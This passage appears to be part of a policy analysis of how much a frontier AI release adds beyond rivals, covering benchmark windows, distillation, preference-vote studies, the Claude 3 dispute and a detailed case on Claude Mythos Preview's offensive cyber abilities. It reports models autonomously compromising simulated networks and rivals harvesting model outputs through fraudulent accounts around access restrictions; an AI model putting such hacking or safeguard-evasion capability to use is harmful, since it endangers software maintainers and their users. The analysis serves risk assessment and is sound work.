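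The window should therefore be about as long as the usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which was at least 33 days for Astra and about seven months for GPT-4. One reason to keep it from running much past three months is that even a company that only copies may need about that long to train a model. A rival model that comes out within three months was probably already in training at the time of the release, while a later one may have been influenced by it.

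The length of the window can determine whether a release looks novel. With no window, Astra's novel remainder on Epoch AI's index is 2 points. A 60-day window leaves it unchanged, because no rival scored higher in that time. A 90-day window includes Claude Fable 5.2, which passed Astra after 67 days, so the remainder falls to zero. A two-day window includes Astra and reduces Fable 5.1's remainder from 1.5 points to zero. Lengthening the window can reduce a release's remainder but never increase it, because it can only add rivals. An analyst should fix the length before looking at the scores, or report results for several lengths.

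A fixed 90-day window also assumes that a rival already held a model it released on day 89 but not one it released on day 91. Past delays between completion and release can be used to estimate the probability instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's last three models took 30, 60 and 120 days. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra, and only one of the three delays was that long, so the chance that Anthropic already had Fable 5.2 when Astra came out would be about one in three. Astra's expected remainder would then be two thirds of 2 points, or 1.3. The delays that outsiders can document are mostly minimums, like Astra's 33 days, so treating them as full delays underestimates that chance and overstates how novel the release was.

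## How a release changes what rivals do

Subtracting shared progress gives a fair estimate only if rivals would have made that progress without the developer. They would probably have made most of it, but a release can help them. Rivals learn what is possible and therefore where to spend their research budgets. They can also train on the model's answers, and investors may put more money into the whole field.

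A release can also change when and how rivals release their own models. After DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, several other Chinese companies did the same with their models. Baidu had been committed to closed models but dropped that commitment with ERNIE 4.5, and Epoch AI notes that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a motive. If a rival wants to release three months sooner and still beat the model it is responding to, it can't cut much from training, so it is more likely to cut safety testing or product work.

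Some effects go the other way. A successful release takes customers and revenue from rivals, which may slow them down.

### Splitting the shared progress

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer went from 140 points to 155 while its best rival reached 152, so 12 of the developer's 15 points were shared progress. Suppose the rival would have gained 8 of those 12 points anyway and gained the other 4 because its researchers studied the developer's old model and trained on its answers. Without the old model, the rival would now be at 148.

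| | Developer's best model | Rival's best model | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both releases | 155 | 152 | 155 |
| Old model only | 140 | 152 | 152 |
| Neither release | below 140 | 148 | 148 |

The new release still adds 3 points on launch day, because the rival would keep its 4 extra points even if the developer cancelled the new model. But the two releases together added 7 points, and an analyst who subtracts all 12 would credit the developer with only 3. If the old model had instead set the rival back 2 points by taking its customers, the rival would have reached 154 without it, and the two releases together would have added only 1 point.

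The new model may in turn help rivals next year. A developer deciding whether to release it should count that help too, although it won't appear in any launch-day score. Analysts have to infer the split between 8 and 4 from what rivals do after a release, because nobody can observe a world in which the old model never came out.

### Copying after a demonstration

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, several other laboratories released their own reasoning models within months, some of them using several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used about ten times as many for o1.

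This looks like imitation. Researchers elsewhere had been experimenting with similar training methods, but on one common reading they committed large resources only after OpenAI had shown that the methods worked. But companies that followed so quickly may already have been close. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, either Anthropic learned nearly everything it needed from the announcement, and most of its gain from reasoning belongs with the 4 points that a release caused, or it had already done most of the work, and most of the gain belongs with the 8 points that would have come anyway.

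AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is easier to interpret because there is a record of what its imitators knew. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew the general design, but DeepMind didn't publish the details until 15 July 2021, the day the academics published their own program, RoseTTAFold. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used roughly half as much computing power as DeepMind. A demonstration and an outline of the design were enough for the team to build a good but less accurate copy.

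Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower needs months for a new training run, plus time and computing power to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, and they wouldn't need to if they could simply copy. Large laboratories also learn from their smaller rivals by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Economists have found large spillovers between firms in other industries, but not large enough to offset a tenfold gap. In one study, a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%.

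That argument is about whether poorer companies can catch up, and it doesn't imply that spillovers are small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have the computing power to use a good idea soon after they learn of it. A release by one of them could therefore cause a larger share of the other two's progress than of the progress of a company with a tenth of their resources.

### Training on a rival's outputs

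A company can also copy a model without knowing how it works. It sends the model many questions through the paid interface, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. People in the industry usually call this distillation, though in the original method the model being trained had access to the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next word, not just its answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers. Both companies have a commercial interest in these accusations. Fortune (2026) wrote that the line between such campaigns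 and standard industry practice is unclear, and Anthropic itself describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way for laboratories to make cheaper versions of their own models.

The alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), to pass much of R1's ability on to smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Companies still have to train their models by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and a leading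 laboratory can withhold its best model from rivals.

The effect of any single release may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a company that loses access to one model can train on another model's answers. Some analysts compare models' characteristic word choices to guess which other models' answers they were trained on. One such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's, although Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence. If Anthropic had not offered Claude, the three Chinese companies could have bought answers from OpenAI or Google. They would have lost only the benefit of whatever Claude does better, though that might be substantial in software engineering, where Claude has usually been strong.

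Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do better on particular benchmarks than in general use. If so, the developer's true lead in the example is more than 3 points.

### What preference votes show

If releases push rivals to improve, developers should improve more when their rivals are stronger. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) tested something close to this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using data from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, both overall and for categories such as coding, maths and creative writing.

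The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For their main test, the researchers used the 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. In each of eight categories, they compared how far the old model had trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved on the old one. For every additional 10 points the old model had trailed by, the new one improved by an additional 4.8 points (a coefficient of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.117).

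Chance could produce part of this pattern. If unlucky votes gave the old model too low a rating, both the gap and the later improvement would look too large. The researchers corrected for this and checked how large the error could be by splitting 116,257 individual comparisons into random halves. Chance alone produced a coefficient of only about 0.10.

Developers therefore do improve more where they lag. But a gap can be wide because the developer's own model is weak or because the rival's is strong, and only the second would suggest a reaction to rivals. Raman and colleagues separated the two in a further regression. Leaving out the terms for each developer's usual strength in a category and for the calendar quarter, their result was

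new rating = 0.363 × old rating − 0.078 × best rival's rating

Subtracting the old rating from both sides gives the improvement:

improvement = −0.637 × old rating − 0.078 × best rival's rating

In the study, developers whose old model scored 10 points lower improved by 6.4 points more with their next model. Those whose best rival scored 10 points higher improved by 0.8 points less, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no effect (the coefficient's standard error is 0.116, and the 95% interval runs from about 3.1 points less to 1.5 points more). The study therefore found no evidence that stronger rivals lead to stronger next models. Developers seem to fix their own weaknesses, which they might do without any competition.

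This result doesn't rule out the spillovers described above. The regression's term for the calendar quarter absorbs anything that raises the whole field at once. If every laboratory had built reasoning models in the same quarter because of o1, the regression would have attributed their gains to that quarter and none to OpenAI. The researchers also measured the best rival's rating just before the new model came out, when the new model's developer had probably finished most of its training. The test could easily miss a reaction that took six months.

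Votes measure what people prefer, which depends on tone and layout as well as ability. They are useful for seeing whether developers with similar products converge. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first- and tenth-placed models shrank by 53%. But voters comparing two answers learn little about whether a model can break into a computer network or finish a week-long project. Votes also can't show what a rival would have built without a particular release. Raman and colleagues say their results don't establish causation, because competition and model development evolve together.

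### "Someone else would have released it anyway"

Developers and their defenders often argue that a release makes no difference because someone else would have released the same thing. For that to be true, five premises have to hold:

1. A rival has the capability.
2. The rival would release it.
3. It would do so about as soon and as widely.
4. Its safeguards would be about as good.
5. It is not itself reacting to the developer's plans.

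Public scores are weak evidence of whether a rival has the capability. A rival's model may match the released model on a general index but lack a specific ability, such as Claude Fable 5.2's skill in simulated robotics. Public scores can also understate what rivals have, because they miss privately held models, such as GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. The best evidence is a test of the rival's model on the specific task, or a dated result that the model produced.

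A company may also have a model and never sell it, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's Model 2. But only one of several rivals has to release a model. If three rivals each had a 50% chance of releasing within three months and decided independently, the chance that at least one would release would be 87.5%. The chance is lower if they tend to hold back together because the same danger worries all three.

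Even a rival that was certain to release a model might release it later or, as Google at first did with Gemini 4 Carbon, to fewer people. A delay of even a few weeks matters to a hospital that is still installing updates. A delay helps only if people use it, and the usual objection is that few will prepare for a model they have never heard of. That is a good objection if the delay is unannounced, but a developer can warn the people most at risk when the delay begins.

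Two equally capable models can also carry very different risks. Publishing a model's weights creates risks that a rival's release through a monitored interface would not, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and nobody can recall it. Defenders of release answer that people with bad intentions will choose the least protected model available, so once one such model is out, another adds little. This is probably right for determined attackers who know their options, but it is less convincing for someone who acts on impulse with whatever model they already use.

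The premise about how rivals react is the hardest to check. Two companies might each release only because they expect the other to. Each could then truthfully say that its rival was about to release, but neither would have released if both had expected the other to wait. A developer therefore needs to estimate how likely its rival would be to release if the developer held back. The rival might be 90% likely to release within three months under both companies' current plans, but only 50% likely if the developer announced that it would wait.

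A defender can reply that several companies are near the frontier, so the others would keep up the competitive pressure whatever one of them did. That is plausible for 2026, and the small coefficient that Raman and colleagues found weakly supports it. It was less plausible in spring 2023, when very few companies had models anywhere near GPT-4.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A release can still have little effect when a premise is false, so the other 67% is not the chance that the release matters greatly. For example, if a rival would have released the same model two weeks later with the same safeguards, one premise would be slightly false, but the release would have almost no effect. Estimating how much later the capability would have arrived, and for whom, is more useful than asking whether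 someone else would have released it.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Many people who worried about AI risk had thought Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, and they argued for months about whether it had done so.

Anthropic had published something close to such a policy. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it explained that it generally kept its capabilities research private "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and begun to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. This was a counterfactual judgement about the first Claude, with no promise about later models.

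Some people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, believed that Anthropic had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz got this impression from a conversation with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Critics quoted this in reply to *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending the release of Claude 3, and pointed out that Anthropic was advertising the model as the smartest on the market. An Anthropic employee answered that colleagues had only shared general thoughts about strategy, which had turned into a commitment as people repeated them. Another participant found it implausible that a company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could have kept such a promise.

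Whether Anthropic broke its word affects how far people should trust its other commitments, but not whether the release changed anything. On the published benchmarks, the largest model, Claude 3 Opus, added little. Anthropic's main table compared it with the original GPT-4 from March 2023, but OpenAI's updated GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, scored higher than Opus on every benchmark with results for both. Opus seemed to be ahead on GPQA, a set of science questions, and some users soon preferred it for programming. For most purposes, though, customers could already buy a model that was as good.

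*Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that the release might even slow the field down. With one clear leader, investors might give OpenAI X billion dollars. With two comparable companies, each could expect lower profits, and investors might give them X/3 each, so total investment would fall by a third. It is just as conceivable that investment would rise, since a second company's success shows investors that they can back someone other than the leader. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since increased their spending on computing power enormously. This fits poorly with the idea that competition would discourage investors, although nobody knows how much OpenAI would have raised without a comparable rival.

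GPT-5 came out 17 months after Claude 3, although some critics had expected OpenAI to rush it out in response. OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model, ten weeks after Claude 3 and previewed o1 after six months. Competition from Anthropic may have brought either of them forward, but the dates don't show whether it did.

Later events are better evidence about Anthropic's restraint. When the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, someone asked it whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. By that person's account, Anthropic said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. Two years later, Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. Claude 3 gave customers little that they couldn't already get, but the revenue and investment it attracted presumably helped pay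 for later models that did lead. An estimate of its counterfactual impact made in March 2024 would have left that effect out.

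## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Anthropic sold access to Claude 3 to the public, but two years later it announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities".

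Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and thought some of them might be less careful. It tried to use the time before then through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could search their own software for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important programs also received it for this purpose. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage. Some partners had already had the model for several weeks when the project was announced.

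The value of such a head start depends on how far behind the rivals are. Anthropic's announcement gave little evidence of this, because it compared the model's security benchmark results with those of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6.

### The case that GPT-5.5 was just as good

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. Sceptics soon pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on several security benchmarks, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that outside testing suggested a security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. If that was right, Anthropic's partners got these capabilities a few weeks before OpenAI could have offered them, and the alarm was out of proportion to the release.

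Some security practitioners objected instead that the ability was not new. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a researcher with early access to Mythos Preview who said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". The researcher agreed that Mythos Preview was better and needed less detailed instructions, but said that the hard part was checking and repairing flaws without breaking anything. In the researcher's view, the model had mostly added to the backlog of bugs to fix.

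The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence either way. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and had made an alarmed video about the model in April, lists several other explanations in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* For example, safeguards may have been working, victims may not yet have noticed the breaches, and criminals may be slow to change their habits. The benchmark results are a more serious argument, because a tie between the two models would mean that Mythos added almost no new capability.

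### Seven months and three months

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one cyber index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

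It is tempting to subtract and say that Anthropic led OpenAI by four months. But each lead is measured from the trend line on the model's own release date, and the line keeps rising between one release and the next. If the trend rises by *r* points a month and GPT-5.5 came out *d* months after Mythos Preview, then

gap in score = (7 − 3 − d) × r

Both models came out in April, so *d* is less than one, and the gap equals between three and four months of progress at the trend rate. If OpenAI had released a model in August that was also three months ahead of trend, the subtraction would still have given four months, even though the two models would have had the same score.

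The margins of error matter more than this correction. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about ten months. The real interval is probably narrower, because a mistake in the trend line or in a benchmark's difficulty shifts both estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI published intervals only for each model's distance from the trend, so they don't show how much narrower. Mythos Preview was probably ahead, but the index gives only a rough estimate of how far.

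### Why some tests showed a tie

Epoch AI traces much of the dispute to confusion between two versions of the model. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Project Glasswing's partners received was much stronger.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both checkpoints on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over step by step without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion by any model. The early checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability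 advancing?* added results for the newer checkpoint and for GPT-5.5. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

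The early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview appeared about equal to GPT-5.5 on both ranges, but the newer checkpoint did better than GPT-5.5 on both. Ten attempts is a small number, but if the two models were equally good, a difference this large in Mythos Preview's favour would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain was novel. With Opus 4.6 as the predecessor, Anthropic gained six completions in ten attempts on The Last Ones. No rival had completed the range by 7 April, so the whole gain was novel on that date. A one-month comparison window includes GPT-5.5, which makes three of the six completions shared progress. On Cooling Tower, the novel gain is three completions with either window.

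Saturation was the other source of confusion. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym, two of the tests people first used to compare it with GPT-5.5. CyberGym was also the test on which Anthropic's announcement showed a large gain over Opus 4.6. AISI's shorter tasks had the same problem. Six of them take human experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The two models' results differed clearly on the ranges.

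Newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out in time for Epoch AI's analysis and account for much of the seven months. Part of the rest comes from a jump in Mythos Preview's score on SCONE-Bench, which is less solid evidence. Anthropic created and ran that test, and Epoch AI took the score of 100% from Anthropic's remark that the model had exploited every flaw tested.

### Exploiting a flaw and finding one

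Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Finding a flaw means noticing that a program could go wrong in a way that matters for security. Exploiting it means working out how to use it to make the program do something its owner doesn't allow. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it.

There is good evidence of an advance in exploiting flaws. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index measure that skill, usually by giving the model a description of a known flaw and checking whether it can exploit it. Anthropic's own trials also show an advance. Wiblin cites one on a version of Firefox, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Because this trial compares two Anthropic models, it can't show a lead over OpenAI, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to a choice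 of settings.

There was no comparable test for finding flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for this skill. The closest was a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find flaws in open-source programs and gets some credit for making a program crash. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a moderate improvement over another Anthropic model, but the test mixes the two skills and included no models from other companies.

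Epoch AI counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. The number was 2.42 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times in May. More were probably on the way, because it takes time for a newly found flaw to reach the public record.

### What the money bought

The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with a lot of funding. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free usage, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. Many copies of a model can search for flaws at once, so organisations with a larger budget can find more flaws even if the model is no better. The organisations had also just heard that their software had many flaws, which gave them a reason to assign more staff to the search.

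The May figure of 362 recorded flaws is consistent with either a small or a large contribution from the new model. If Opus 4.6 would have found 330 flaws with the same money and attention, the new model accounts for only 32 of the extra 262. If Opus 4.6 would have found 150, the new model accounts for 212.

The partners' own reports are inconclusive. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, told Axios it had found 75 bugs where it would normally find five to ten a month, but it had used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Partners had free use of the model, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as neutral.

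There is some direct evidence that older models could already do much of this work. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic chose to showcase. If it holds, this result is striking because small models are cheap enough to run on a very large scale. But recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it if someone has already picked out the right part of the program. A model that flags nearly all code as flawed would also recognise the real flaws, but they would be hard to pick out among the false alarms.

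The other example is curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI reads this as a sign that older AI had already caught whatever Mythos Preview would have caught. That is a fair reading, but curl is also a weak test of a model's ability, because an excellent model and a mediocre one will both find almost nothing in a program with so few flaws left. Years of human auditing may have removed as many of its flaws as the AI scanners did.

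Firefox is more informative because Mozilla used an older model and a newer one within a few months. By Wiblin's rough count, Firefox had about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. The number rose to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with software built to direct the search, and to 423 in April. Of the April fixes, 271 came from the search with Mythos Preview, though the model had not found about 37 of those. Wiblin concludes that the software and the new model both made a large difference. This looks right, although nobody has said whether Mozilla spent the same in April as in March, and Mozilla may have been improving the software throughout.

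Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Results from two companies call that advantage into question. Palo Alto Networks had a false-alarm rate of about 30% before it adapted the models to its own systems. XBOW, a firm that uses AI to test customers' security, found that Mythos Preview was not as good at confirming that a flaw was exploitable as it was at spotting the flaw in source code.

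### The experiment that would settle it

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending, a researcher would give old and new models the same code and budget. Several obvious ways of doing this would favour either the old models or the new ones.

Each model should search the same set of programs, frozen as they were before Project Glasswing began. If the old model searches first and the maintainers repair what it finds, the new model can find only the flaws that remain, as may have happened with curl. The researcher would also have to exclude flaws that were public when any of the models was in training, since a model may remember them.

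Marking the models' reports is harder. A list of the flaws that people have repaired since April would be a biased answer key, because Mythos Preview found many of them and would get credit for finding them again. Experts would have to examine every report from every model without knowing which model wrote it.

The budget should be measured in money, because that is what limits a defender or a criminal. After the free period, Anthropic charged partners $25 for every million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote, so a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same sum. Running the experiment at several budgets would show whether those extra attempts make up for lower ability. Suppose Opus 4.6 found 40 serious flaws for $10,000, Mythos Preview found 80 for the same amount, and Opus 4.6 found the same 80 for $50,000. Mythos Preview would then have cut the cost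 of finding those flaws by 80%, but it would not have found any that Opus 4.6 couldn't. If Opus 4.6 instead levelled off at 50 however much the researcher spent, the other 30 would be evidence of a new ability.

Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 shows only how much Anthropic improved on its own earlier model. To measure what Mythos Preview adds beyond other developers' models, the experiment should also include GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model. It should also record how many hours the experts spent on each confirmed flaw, because Epoch AI expects the advantage to be in expert time, which practitioners say is the bottleneck.

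### How long the lead lasted

GPT-5.5 closed part of the gap within weeks. If OpenAI had then stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would have reached Mythos Preview's score in early August, four months after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. OpenAI had an internal version of GPT-6 Astra by then, and began selling the model on 3 September, 149 days after the announcement.

Two results suggest that Astra had caught up by then. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests that had shown Mythos Preview's lead. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included the vulnerabilities used in the test, so it built a second version from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version, but OpenAI did not include Mythos Preview in that comparison.

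The other result came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Zero Energy completed | Median time | Median cost |
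|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | never | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI has not yet published a run of Zero Energy with any Anthropic model, so its results can't show directly that Astra surpassed Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview failed four times in ten on a small, weakly defended network, while Astra never failed on a hardened one. Astra was tested with OpenAI's safeguards off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These limits matter more for estimating what Astra could do to a real company than for comparing the two models, because the earlier ranges also had no defenders and the models there also began with access to the network.

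So the remainder over OpenAI probably lasted no more than five months in public, and perhaps less than four if the August version of Astra was already as good at security. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, may have ended it even sooner. Sol's failure on Zero Energy doesn't rule that out, because Mythos Preview might have failed on it too.

### When anyone could download it

Project Glasswing's partners were less worried about OpenAI, which puts safeguards on its models, than about criminals eventually being able to download an equally good model and remove its safeguards. For that risk, the relevant rival is the best open-weight model.

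In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about level with Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it tested the models in few simulated environments. It also warned that the lag could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

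The successor, GLM-5.3, was out by 17 September, when the US government's CAISI published an assessment of it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". By that account, Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted at most 163 days.

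Epoch AI's cyber index is less clear on this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the publication date of 16 October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, which could be before or after Mythos Preview was announced. Counting back from GLM-5.3's own release gives mid-March at the latest, when the best closed models were still those of February. In that case, GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview, which still had its lead in mid-October after more than six months.

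Anthropic's statement and Epoch AI's figure can both be roughly right, because a model may be able to do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview but succeed less often. The earlier date is safer for defenders to plan by. It gives Project Glasswing a little over five months, plus the weeks before the announcement. According to Fasano and colleagues, partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software in that time. How much this protected users depends on how many of the flaws maintainers fixed, and how many users installed the fixes, before September. Some of the 10,000 would have been found without Mythos Preview if older models were as good at finding flaws as the curl case suggests.

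### Ability and lead

Wiblin thinks much of this argument is irrelevant to most people. In Wiblin's view, society's response should depend much more on what AI can do in absolute terms and where the trend is heading than on whether one model is far ahead of the others. A hospital with a serious flaw in its records system is in danger if attackers have a model that can exploit it, whoever made the model. If GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, as the sceptics said, that is worse news for the hospital, because the ability is spreading faster.

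The sceptics' evidence therefore supports a conclusion about Anthropic's release but is little help in judging the danger. Insurance Journal reports, for example, that Google announced on 11 May that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Mythos Preview was available only to organisations that Anthropic had chosen, so the group had probably used a different model.

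The lead still matters for judging how much time a restricted release gives maintainers to fix vulnerabilities. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave them five months if rivals were five months behind, but would have protected nobody for long if rivals were level.

A response based on absolute ability also needs a sound estimate of that ability. Wiblin now admits that the April video overstated it by describing Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He explains that finding serious flaws in a system is not the same as combining enough of them to get in, and that some devices, such as iPhones, are exceptionally hard to break into. AISI's ranges come closer to measuring what a model can do to a whole network, but so far the institute has published results only for networks that nobody was defending.

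## Using the comparison to decide on a release

Developers' safety policies distinguish between absolute and marginal risk, which is similar to the distinction between ability and lead. Absolute risk is all the risk a model poses, and marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without AI or one in which rivals' models are already available. GovAI points out that marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. But estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline.

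Suppose that in a trial 30 out of every 100 novices manage to break into a test network with help from a new model.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only a search engine | 10 | 20 |
| Best model of 2023 | 14 | 16 |
| Best rival model today | 28 | 2 |

All three answers are correct. A government that wants to know how much AI helps attackers needs the figure of 20, while a developer needs the figure of 2 to see what its own release adds. The 2023 baseline is useful for comparing releases in different years because it stays the same.

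Companies have chosen different baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for judging how much a model helps with new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. When GovAI compared company policies in October 2025, Amazon's baseline was public research and existing tools such as internet search, while Microsoft's also included the open-weight models available at the time. The same model could therefore exceed Amazon's threshold but not Microsoft's.

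### How small steps add up

Suppose the new model in the trial belongs to developer A, and four other developers then each release a model that is 2 points better than the best one available.

| Developer | Novices who succeed | Above the best rival | Above no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 32 | 2 | 22 |
| C | 34 | 2 | 24 |
| D | 36 | 2 | 26 |
| E | 38 | 2 | 28 |

If every company allows itself up to 3 points above the best rival, all five releases pass. Each company can truthfully report that it changed little, yet attackers' success rate has risen from 28% to 38%. Two more rounds would raise it to 58%. GovAI compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep".

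The same rule would have blocked a single developer from going from 28% to 38% in one release. It limits the size of each increase but not the total, so it favours frequent small releases. A company that counts its own earlier models as part of the baseline could even make the whole increase alone, 2 points at a time.

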